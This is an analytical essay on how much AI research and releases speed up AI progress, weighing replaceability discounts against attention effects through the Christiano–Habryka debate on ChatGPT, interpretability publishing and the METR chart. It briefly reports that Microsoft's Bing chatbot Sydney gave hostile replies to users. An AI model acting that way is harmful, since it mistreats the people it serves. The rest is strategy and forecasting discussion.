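# Attention effects of AI research and the replaceability discount

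## How a publication's effect on AI progress is discounted

Capabilities acceleration is how much sooner a given level of AI ability arrives because of a particular action, such as publishing a paper or releasing a model. People usually measure it in days or weeks. Every estimate depends on a counterfactual, a guess about what would have happened without the action. Other researchers might have had the same idea a few months later, in which case the paper brought progress forward by much less than it seems to have. The replaceability discount is the amount by which people reduce their estimates for this reason. Whether the same discount should apply to the publicity that a paper or release attracts is less settled. No single paper sets out that argument in full, and its parts are scattered across forum debates, economics, the study of science and recent events in AI.

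The people who worry most about capabilities acceleration work on AI safety, especially on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Many of them think the first very powerful systems could do catastrophic harm if they arrive before anyone has solved it, so they want more time, but their own research can bring those systems sooner. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on it, and the company later used it in ChatGPT. Some safety researchers responded to this kind of worry by publishing less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, according to the forum post *I Would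 Have Solved Alignment*.

Paul Christiano, who led part of the RLHF work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work could have made no difference in either direction. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. Replaceability therefore reduces an effect without eliminating it, and the useful question is by how much. In the same discussion, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks.

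### The formula for ideas

Suppose a paper contains a training method that makes the whole field progress 2% faster. Each week after publication, the field makes 1.02 weeks of progress at the old pace, a gain of 0.02 weeks per week. Call this rate r. The horizon, H, is the time from publication to the date at which the estimate stops. If nobody else would have found the method before that date, the total gain is r × H. People often set the horizon to end when very powerful AI exists, since a speed-up after that comes too late to matter.

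Now suppose that somebody else would have found the method after a waiting time W. For the first W weeks the actual world moves faster than the counterfactual one. Then the counterfactual world gets the method too, both worlds move at the same higher speed, and the lead stops growing. It doesn't disappear, because the actual world keeps the head start it has already built up, which is r × W. The share of the original estimate that survives is therefore

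(r × W) / (r × H) = W / H.

If r = 2%, the horizon is 260 weeks (five years) and the waiting time is 26 weeks, the paper advances AI progress by 0.02 × 260 = 5.2 weeks before the discount. After the discount, it advances progress by 0.02 × 26 = 0.52 weeks, or about 3.6 days, which is a tenth (26/260) of the original effect.

That share does not depend on r, so two people who strongly disagree about how useful the method is can still agree on the discount, as long as they agree on how long the wait would have been. If the wait would have lasted past the horizon, there is no discount.

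W is an expected time, averaged over the possible outcomes, so an estimate based only on the most likely outcome can be too low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival finds the method after 13 weeks and a 10% chance that nobody finds it before the 260-week horizon. The most likely wait is 13 weeks, but the expected wait, counted only up to the horizon, is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 260 = 37.7 weeks, and 26 of those weeks come from the unlikely outcome.

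The formula also leaves out what the rival does with the time saved. In *Superintelligence 29* (2015), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace described replaceability as a rearrangement of who works on what. If one person solves a mathematics question, the answer arrives somewhat earlier, and whoever would have solved it later does something else. If the rival moves on to other AI research, r × W is too low.

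*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this whole line of reasoning. One of its arguments is that progress in a research direction looks exponential until the direction is exhausted, so taking a small step slightly early has large later effects. This seems to confuse a gap in ability with a gap in time. On an exponential curve, the gap in ability between a world where the step comes early and one where it comes later does widen, but the gap in time stays the same. A field that is half a week ahead reaches each later level, including the dangerous one, half a week sooner. Capabilities acceleration is a gap in time. For the lead to grow after the rival's discovery, the early version would have to set off something that the later version would not, and Conjecture doesn't name any such effect.

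Conjecture's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. For example, ten groups might each reach the method independently, the first now and the others at intervals of 26 weeks. If the first group publishes, it can correctly say that this speeds up AI progress by only 0.52 weeks, and the other nine can each correctly say that their own publication changes nothing. But if all ten kept quiet, the field would go without the method for 260 weeks, delaying AI progress by 5.2 weeks.

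In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. They accepted that a publication does less harm if the would-be attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway. But they wanted researchers to leave one version of this argument out of their decisions, that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is about how to choose, so someone can follow it and still want to know how many days were lost because of a particular paper, and W/H is an answer to that question.

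### How long the wait usually is

The discount matters only if W is short compared with H, and a long tradition holds that this is true of ideas. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), pointed to thousands of recorded cases in which scientists working independently made similar discoveries. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Merton took these "multiples" as a sign that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Two years earlier, he had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that a discovery made only once is what needs explaining (quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

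Merton was more careful about inevitability than people who borrow the idea tend to be. He noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders support fewer people, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Some of his multiples are also rediscoveries made years after the original discovery. Inevitability in this sense means that W is finite. With a five-year horizon, an idea that somebody would certainly have found in ten years gets no discount.

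Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on a much larger scale. Merton had collected 264 cases, and the largest collection before theirs, Dean Simonton's, had 1,434 and took a decade of manual searching. Li and colleagues used citations to select 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that had displaced older work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing what it built on. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. Breakthroughs did come in multiples, but the number of versions per discovery followed a long-tailed distribution, as it did in Merton's and Simonton's collections. Merton had expected a Poisson distribution, which would appear if every discovery had the same average number of finders.

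That result matters more for the discount than the main claim about inevitability. If a few ideas have many finders and most have few, a typical W taken from the history of science will be far off for most individual papers. The citation method also overcounts shared discoveries, since two papers can replace the same predecessor in later citations without containing the same idea.

The best evidence on actual waiting times comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a repository where journals require scientists to upload their structures before publication. The repository keeps each upload hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for structures that two or more teams had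 each uploaded before the other's release, so that neither could have copied. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

In those races W was months at most, because the losing team already had the finished result. The 5% is a lower bound on how often a rival is close behind, since it leaves out teams that were still running experiments and teams that would have started a little later. But each protein has one right structure, and everybody can see which structures are missing. There is no such list of new ways to train models, so one would expect rivals to converge more often on protein structures than on training methods.

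Hill and Stein also asked 822 authors in the field to estimate the chance that a competitor would beat them to print between submission and publication. The average estimate was 27%, but the actual rate in the data was 3%. If AI researchers also overestimate how close their rivals are, they will set W too low and discount too much.

There is little agreement about W for RLHF. Christiano thought it increasingly overdetermined that somebody would have developed it. A critic in the comments replied that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built an RLHF pipeline, and that it hardly counted because many of the same people had moved there from OpenAI. Conjecture added that few researchers were then working at the cutting edge, that they felt little market pressure before ChatGPT, and that an idea obvious to one person may not be obvious to others.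 Money and people have poured into the field since then, which should make waits shorter now than in 2020, though nobody knows by how much.

### Content and attention

A publication's methods, results and code let other people do things they could not do before, and the resulting speed-up in AI progress is its technical effect. A publication or release can also speed up progress by attracting money, staff or effort from people who notice it, which is its attention effect. An obscure paper may change how every lab trains its models without any newspaper coverage, while a polished demonstration of a technique specialists have known for years may persuade an investor to fund a new company.

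The distinction goes back to *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which catalogued ways that true information can cause harm and separated several by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, and Bostrom held that this increases risk "even when these ideas or data are already 'known'".

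Bostrom thought that discussing an already public idea can do further harm because it makes the idea more salient. There are so many ways to do harm that an adversary must search widely for the one most likely to work, and anyone who points to a few potent options shortens the search. In his example, a country that focuses its public discussion on defence against viral attacks may signal to an enemy that viral weapons are more promising to pursue than conventional explosives.

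Bostrom based this argument on how search works and offered no measurements. He was writing about enemies, but the reasoning seems to carry over to an AI company deciding where to put its next hundred engineers, because the company also faces a long list of published ideas and cannot try them all. The kinds of hazard overlap in practice. Bostrom counted merely demonstrating that something is possible as an idea hazard, and a striking model release often does that while also attracting publicity.

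Attention also affects the formula for ideas indirectly. Part of Merton's condition for a near-inevitable discovery is that enough investigators turn their attention to the problem, so publicity that draws people to a problem should shorten W for the next idea in it.

The replaceability discount gives a speed-up of zero for Bostrom's case of an idea that everyone could already have read, because the waiting time for the idea is zero. But Bostrom's point is that publicity can still have an effect. A discount for attention would have to use the time until some other event drew people to the same idea. Shevlane and Dafoe ask similarly whether defenders already knew about a problem that a paper warns of. W/H also assumes that the rival's version is as good as the original, so that once it appears, progress runs at the same speed as it would have with the original. A training method works the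 same whoever finds it, but it is much less clear that a later burst of publicity would have the same effect as an earlier one, or that the lead gained from the earlier one would last. W/H may therefore not be the right share to keep when what a publication brought forward was people's attention.

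## The case for counting attention at full weight

Some people who accept the discount for ideas refuse to apply it to publicity. If a release persuades investors to put money into AI, they count all of the resulting speed-up, even when rivals were only months away from the same technique. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* said that ChatGPT had drawn billions into capabilities research from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The commenter added that a Peking University professor had just told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The commenter concluded that, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the race, but this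 sets aside the counterfactual, which is what the dispute is about.

A more careful version of the argument has four premises:

1. Other people would soon have had the idea.
2. The publicity came from this source, at this moment and in this form.
3. A later rediscovery is not news, or is news to a different audience.
4. The money, firms and rivalries that publicity sets in motion do not wait for the rediscovery.

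So the idea's discount does not carry over to the publicity.

Premise 1 is a concession that helps show the stakes. In the earlier example, a tenth of the technical effect remained after the discount. If the publicity around the same release brought very powerful AI four weeks closer, applying the idea's discount to that effect would leave 0.4 weeks, or just under three days, while counting attention at full weight would leave all four weeks.

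The usual evidence for premise 2 is ChatGPT. Its success appeared to have surprised OpenAI, according to a New York Times report summarised in Willison (2023). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that it went viral because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users, had made it easy for anyone to try, and had released it to a public that hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3 in 2020. Ease of access and public inattention are not techniques that a rival could rediscover. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in early 2023 that the underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had developed, so a company could have the technique without the publicity. However, the New York Times also reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, which suggests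 that it expected one of them to attract the attention instead.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A second chatbot is less newsworthy than the first, but only because the first one exists. If nobody had released ChatGPT, the next similar chatbot would have been the first. The premise therefore depends on its other claim, that the later version would have reached a different audience. That could easily happen, since a rival might use the method inside a product without announcing it, or describe it in a paper that only specialists read.

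There is good evidence that investment came quickly, as premise 4 requires. ChatGPT drew a million users in five days, and by late January 2023 Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*. Six weeks after the launch, Daniel (2023) described a contest among Alphabet, Apple and thousands of startups in *There's a brewing 'AI arms race'*. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and might have invested more anyway, but six weeks is shorter than most guesses about how long a rival would have needed.

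### The missing premise

The four premises show that the waiting time for the idea is the wrong quantity for discounting attention. Counting attention at full weight also requires assuming that nothing else would have drawn similar money and effort before the horizon.

A substitute event is a later release that would have drawn similar attention if the actual one had not happened. It doesn't have to contain the same idea. Suppose a release leads investors to put $10 billion into AI, and that without it a different release six months later would have led them to put in $7 billion. The actual release then added $3 billion and moved the other $7 billion forward by six months. Someone who counts attention at full weight treats all $10 billion as new.

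The speed of the reaction doesn't settle this. Money that moves within six weeks of a paper certainly came before the rediscovery, but how much the paper sped it up depends on when it would have moved without the paper. Attention could even deserve a larger discount than the idea, because an obscure method may go years without being rediscovered, while impressive AI demonstrations come along every few months.

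One reply is that nobody knows the counterfactual well enough to subtract anything. In another forum debate, about how many companies are near the frontier of AI, a commenter was sceptical of any argument that others would have done the bad thing anyway. The commenter thought such arguments tend to assume too much certainty and miss effects that are hard to compute in advance, such as one more serious competitor showing other firms that competing is possible. This is a fair warning against confident discounts, but it justifies a wide range of estimates, with a discount of zero at one end.

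### Habryka's $10 billion

Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, disagreed in the comments and estimated the size of the attention effect. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already caused. He thought it did this by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He expected most of the increase to come from spending inside Google and across the wider industry, and the figure is unrelated to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

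When Christiano pressed him for his reasoning, Habryka started by guessing total AI investment in 2023. He estimated about $100 billion for new startups and organisations, and another $100–400 billion inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought investment varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off.

| Step | Low case | High case |
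|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years (50% of the total) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Variation due to products (half of that) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of the product variation | 20% | 8% |

Habryka arrived at the $10 billion figure before he made the table. He asked what share of the product variation ChatGPT would have to explain, got 8–20%, and found that about right for what he called by far the biggest AI product of the last few years. He said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy, because a few products have most of the effect and people tend to underestimate the largest. The calculation therefore checks whether $10 billion is believable, but doesn't provide independent evidence for it.

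Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. If one large company spent $50 billion, with $2 of capital for every $1 of salary and an average salary of $300,000, it would have about 55,000 people working on AI, when these companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. This commenter guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, of which $37.5 billion would be product variation. ChatGPT would then have to account for about 27% of that variation, which is above Habryka's range but below the 40% he was willing to consider.

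Christiano raised a statistical point in Habryka's favour. When many independent causes affect a total, their variances add, and each variance is proportional to the square of the effect's size. If the swing due to products has a standard deviation of $50–125 billion, a $10 billion effect explains between (10/125)² = 0.6% and (10/50)² = 4% of the variance. Many effects of that size can coexist, so a critic can't dismiss the estimate just by listing other influences on AI investment.

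Converting dollars into weeks took more guesswork. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of Habryka's total. Christiano accepted that figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and guessed that a 2–5% increase would bring AGI one to two weeks closer. Habryka thought the ChatGPT money would have more effect than average because a good part of it would go directly towards AGI. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds things up only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, and he settled on a multiplier of 3–5 for the ChatGPT money. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks.

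Habryka's own answer was 8–16 weeks. The difference seems to come from two further beliefs that he didn't quantify. He thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies. He also thought the new money would probably add to total investment rather than displace money that was coming anyway. The second belief is close to the missing premise. Christiano's main objection was that Habryka did not subtract the investment that GPT-4, or some rival's chatbot, would have drawn in a few months later.

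He later increased his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after Reuters reported an analysis by the bank UBS that put the chatbot at 100 million monthly users in January 2023. That was probably an overreaction. The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, compared with 13 million visitors a day in the UBS analysis. Willison thought the lower figure was much more reliable, because the higher one came from Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

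All of this is a judgement from early 2023, before GPT-4 came out and before anyone could see how much Google and Microsoft would spend.

Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would increase the number of companies competing to build AGI. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the leading AGI labs of the time, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were fully committed. Another commenter disagreed about regulation, arguing that very large companies often favour rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. Whoever is right, a competitor that enters early may change the race in ways that a later substitute event would not. This is probably the best reason to think the discount for attention is small.

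Habryka also held RLHF responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. On his numbers, that comes to at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI. Part of this gap is unrelated to publicity. Habryka, the critic who had pointed out how few labs had an RLHF pipeline, also doubted premise 1, so his case doesn't depend on the idea being replaceable while the attention is not.

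Habryka found support for this in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in Bing in February 2023, which soon became known for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that no company could sell. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. One badly trained chatbot can't show how well the alternative would have worked if a company had trained it competently.

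### Publishing interpretability research

It is harder to say what counting attention at full weight implies for safety research that appears only as papers and blog posts than for a product like ChatGPT. One example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to find out which parts of a neural network do what. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether such work might speed up AI more than it helps alignment.

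Hobbhahn and Chan found that interpretability research had so far had little technical effect on AI capabilities. The clearest cases were two papers on improving AI systems whose authors confirmed that a core motivation had been Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Hobbhahn and Chan listed general hype about AI among the minor worries. They thought interpretability created much less hype than other AI work, and that this hype might even draw some researchers out of capabilities work.

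Their advice was largely about how widely to share work. A researcher can send a private document to trusted colleagues, post on an alignment forum, put out a preprint or submit to a conference, and each step brings more readers who care about capabilities but not safety. But researchers don't fully control how far their work travels. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

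James Payor made the case against publicity in the comments. He thought that "indiscriminate hype", and work designed to grab attention broadly, probably did net harm, because improving AI systems seemed easier than understanding them and far more people had reasons to do it. He also distrusted the prestige that publicity brings. He thought capabilities researchers would give most of it to work that helped them go faster, and he compared seeking it to drinking from a poisoned well. He admired Anthropic's articles on transformer circuits, which explain how the type of network behind current language models works, and was glad to have read them, but still expected that publishing them had been harmful. As an example, he cited Hyena, a newer network design that he thought had drawn on what such research showed transformers could do. He preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops.

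Hyena is mainly an example of a technical effect, since its designers used the content of the research. It supports the worry about attention only to the extent that publicity led them to it.

Nanda was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit. He replied that publicity for excellent work like transformer circuits gets many researchers hooked on the subject, and that they go on to produce research that helps alignment, which would be huge if it worked. In a statement for the original post, he had said that worrying about indirect acceleration, such as by building up the field, was "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile". But he did want researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without teaching much about interpretability.

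Of Nanda's two answers, the one about recruitment accepts that attention matters and counts its benefits too. Anyone who counts attention at full weight has to do the same, including every safety researcher the publicity brought in. Another commenter thought this settled the question, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. To illustrate with invented numbers, if interpretability had 100 people and capabilities had 10,000, 20 recruits to each would enlarge interpretability by 20% and capabilities by 0.2%. This assumes that the recruits divide evenly, which Payor doubted.

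The other answer is about how to make decisions, and in practice it gives the attention effect no weight, the opposite extreme from Habryka's. But an effect can be large even if it is hard to track, and ChatGPT's was both if Habryka was even roughly right. Nanda's policy makes more sense for a typical interpretability paper, which hardly anyone outside the field reads, than for the rare one that spreads. Hobbhahn and Chan, though, expected a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the impact.

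People in the same thread also disagreed about reach. One participant argued that the work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, was among the most commonly used resources in machine learning courses, so it must make people better at building AI. Another replied that teachers chose it because it was interesting and well presented, and offered to bet that none of it would make a top-ten reading list drawn up by good engineers. That explanation still supports an attention effect, because an article that draws students into machine learning by being interesting affects the field even if it teaches them nothing they later use.

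Interpretability did attract people. In July 2025 Nanda, who now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the subject was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. If many of the recruits would otherwise have done other safety work, the benefit he described in 2023 was smaller than the headcount suggests. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 post on the state of AI safety, also lists ambitious interpretability among several research programmes that have not paid off in a massive way. In a forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic asked whether the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, given that AI companies had a commercial reason to do it themselves. But anyone who counts the harm from publicity at full weight can't fairly discount the benefit on the grounds that it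 would have happened anyway.

### The METR chart

A more recent and far more publicized case from safety research is a chart that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in March 2025. It showed that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, was growing exponentially. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that global stock markets depended on the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and its makers as an obscure group of 30 people.

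This kind of measurement contains no method for building better models, though it can give companies a target, so almost all of any speed-up it causes must come through the attention it gets. One of the chart's main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post critical of such work, argues that the chart shifts power from the general public towards governments, investors and AI companies, though its author is unsure whether the overall effect is bad.

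Counting this attention at full weight would mean holding METR responsible for every dollar the chart helped bring in. Nobody has estimated that sum, and this would be fair only if investors would have found no other reason to spend the money. That is hard to believe, because by METR's own measure the length of task AI could handle grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, and investors could have seen much of that progress by using the products.

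## The case for discounting attention like any idea

In his exchange with Habryka, Paul Christiano argued that investors would have found reasons to spend money on AI even without ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because people badly underrated language models, and that something else would have corrected that view if ChatGPT hadn't, probably GPT-4.

On this view, ChatGPT mostly affected when people found out. Christiano thought it was reasonable to call the release a really destructive decision by OpenAI, but not to treat it as adding $10 billion that would otherwise never have gone into AI. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

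Suppose ChatGPT raised AI spending by $10 billion a year from its launch on 30 November 2022, and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, would have had the same effect without it. ChatGPT then added spending only during the 15 weeks between the two releases, for a total of 10 × 15/52 = $2.9 billion. Without the discount, it would be credited with $50 billion over five years. The discounted figure is about 6% of that, which is again W/H, with a wait W of 15 weeks and a horizon H of 260 weeks.

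This depends on GPT-4 being a good substitute, which Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's success gives some reason to doubt. He attributed much of that success to conversational training and easy access, and a stronger model that only developers used might have gone as unnoticed as GPT-3's successors did. Later in 2023, in the interview *Paul Christiano* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if ChatGPT had made no splash, there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have, and if GPT-4 hadn't, a reasonable chance that GPT-4.5 would have.

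A small chance of a long wait can raise the average a lot, though. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, 117 weeks after ChatGPT. If there was an 80% chance that GPT-4 would have caused the stir and a 20% chance that it wouldn't have come until GPT-4.5, the expected wait is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 117, or about 35 weeks, more than double the 15-week wait for GPT-4. Rival companies' releases would shorten it.

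Christiano also thought that exciting more people would speed up AI less than it once had. In mid-2023, defending the publication of test results on AI agents, he said that many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could and were running short of computing power, investment and trained scientists. He thought the people pushing hardest already knew the models well, so they learned little from publicity.

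The best reply is that this describes the field after ChatGPT. In November 2022, many of the people with the most to learn were executives and investors outside the leading labs, who controlled much of the money.

### More credit than there is to share

Christiano also thought Habryka's figure looked too large next to everything else that affects AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's backing of OpenAI, how well transformers turned out to work, and how OpenAI released GPT-3. If each of these gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total soon exceeds the variation there is to explain. For example, if AI investment typically varies by $100 billion and 30 events each get credit for $10 billion, the credits total $300 billion.

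His later point about variances corrects this, because shares of the variance have to add up to 100% and effect sizes don't. With a standard deviation of $100 billion, the variance is 100² = 10,000. An event that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction contributes 10² = 100, so 100 such events would account for all of the variance. Their sizes add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation.

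The same variance could include 25 events of $20 billion but only four of $50 billion. Habryka's $10 billion for ChatGPT therefore fits easily, as would similar figures for dozens of other events. The objection works only against the claim that many events each had an enormous effect.

The corrected version assumes that the events are independent, but many of those on Christiano's list aren't. Without transformers there would have been no GPT-3, and without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought in $10 billion, removing either transformers or OpenAI removes the whole $10 billion, so each can get full credit. Credits normally add up to more than 100% when several causes are all necessary. There are rules for sharing credit in such cases, but they don't measure how much AI progress would have been delayed without ChatGPT.

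The opposite happens with substitutes. If either ChatGPT or GPT-4 alone would have drawn investors' attention to AI, removing one changes little, so their separate credits add up to less than the total. The accounting objection therefore can't settle whether attention deserves a discount, because that depends on whether ChatGPT had substitutes.

Christiano kept using the objection after correcting it. In his mid-2023 defence of publishing test results, he said that the most extreme worries about acceleration, including worries about media attention, often seemed to attribute far more than 100% of the variance in the pace of progress to their supposed causes. That is a fair warning to someone alarmed by every release in turn. But Habryka was making a claim about a single product, which could account for a very large share of the variance even if all the shares together cannot exceed 100%.

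### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected less than a week. He said the answer depended on how fast investment was growing, how much that growth led to further growth, how quickly returns diminished, and how much skilled people mattered.

The growth rate of investment alone can make a large difference to the estimated speedup. If investment doubles every year, a 2–5% increase equals 1.5 to 3.7 weeks of growth. Money is only one input to AI progress, so AGI moves closer by less than that, and halving these numbers gives roughly Christiano's one to two weeks. If investment grows by only 25% a year, the same increase equals 4.6 to 11.4 weeks of growth. Neither of them set out this calculation, but it shows how people who agree on the size of the increase can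 reach estimates of the speedup that differ severalfold.

Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his figure for the whole effect of ChatGPT, which stands below next to Habryka's.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment that ChatGPT added | Accepts about $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks | No separate figure |
| Multiplier because the money aims at AGI | None given | 3–5 |
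| Later events that would have drawn the money | A huge correction | Little correction, since the money probably adds to the total |
| Total effect of ChatGPT on AGI's arrival | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

They had started much further apart, with Christiano calling the $10 billion totally unreasonable. At the end, Habryka described the two estimates as not enormously far from each other. The ranges still don't overlap, but Habryka's multiplier of 3–5 would explain much of the difference. Christiano also suggested that new companies entering the field, Habryka's biggest worry, probably mattered more than the weeks.

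Christiano's total of one to four weeks is surprisingly large for someone who considers replaceability a huge correction. If ChatGPT's extra investment was worth one to two weeks before any discount, a discount that leaves only 6% would reduce it to less than a day. The original effect would have to be 17 to 69 weeks to leave one to four, which is more than Habryka claimed. Christiano did say that ChatGPT had accelerating effects beyond the money, but it is hard to believe they were that large. More likely, he expected the substitute to come later or have less effect, or he didn't apply the full correction. His total is therefore better evidence for a moderate discount than for one as large as the formula for ideas gives.

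Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote because readers had interpreted it so differently. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. That fits his guess of a few days, since 0.3% of three years is about 3.3 days.

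In the same footnote, he wrote that accelerating "a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week is not a major cost". This treats attention the way the formula for ideas treats a training method, assuming that the wakeup comes either way and the research only changes its date. He thought a week mattered little partly because not much work on reducing AI risk would be lost in a week of 2018. Someone who counts attention at full weight would answer that a later wakeup might have been different. If Google had been first to release a popular chatbot, for example, OpenAI might have attracted much less money, and the race between companies could have gone differently.

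Christiano thought he and Habryka persistently disagreed because he tended to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka saw events as more contingent and random. He found Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies too. A single launch can only change the timing a little if better models, cheaper computing and commercial demand drive investment, but it can change much more if investment depends on which product happens to take off and which executives panic.

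The two sides also interpret the history of chain-of-thought prompting differently. In this method, a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. Christiano said that people had discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it internally before training GPT-3. Conjecture said that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, had known about it for a few years before it spread widely, and that this delay had drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that it caught on when models became good enough to use it productively.

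Christiano's account is plausible, and it supports the view that the idea would have come soon anyway. It is weaker evidence about publicity, because he thought the public had missed years of progress before ChatGPT. People may not notice a model once it works well, even if they notice a method.

### The overhang argument

Christiano argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, they would at best have created an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up and can then produce a sudden jump. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected this and similar effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He also preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI systems costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because low spending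 leaves more room to scale up suddenly.

This goes further than the replaceability discount for ideas. There, the actual world keeps its head start of r × W after the rival's discovery. In the overhang argument the counterfactual world then catches up, so the head start shrinks. If it recovers a share c of the lost time, the share of the original effect that survives is

(W / H) × (1 − c).

Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, he would expect about half of that delay, and maybe even two thirds, to be lost later. For work on AI agents, he guessed that half would come back, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. If c is one half, an event that speeds up progress by 2% and comes 26 weeks early accelerates AI by 0.26 weeks instead of 0.52.

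According to Christiano, spending early uses up the easy gains. If AI labs buy all the available GPUs (the chips they use to train models), they can train bigger models the next year. To scale up again, they have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, to make more, and after that they have to wait for new factories.

Conjecture objected that there is no clear distinction between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, so removing an overhang speeds up AI. Christiano would agree that it does at first, but he claims that progress is slower afterwards, and Conjecture's objection doesn't address that.

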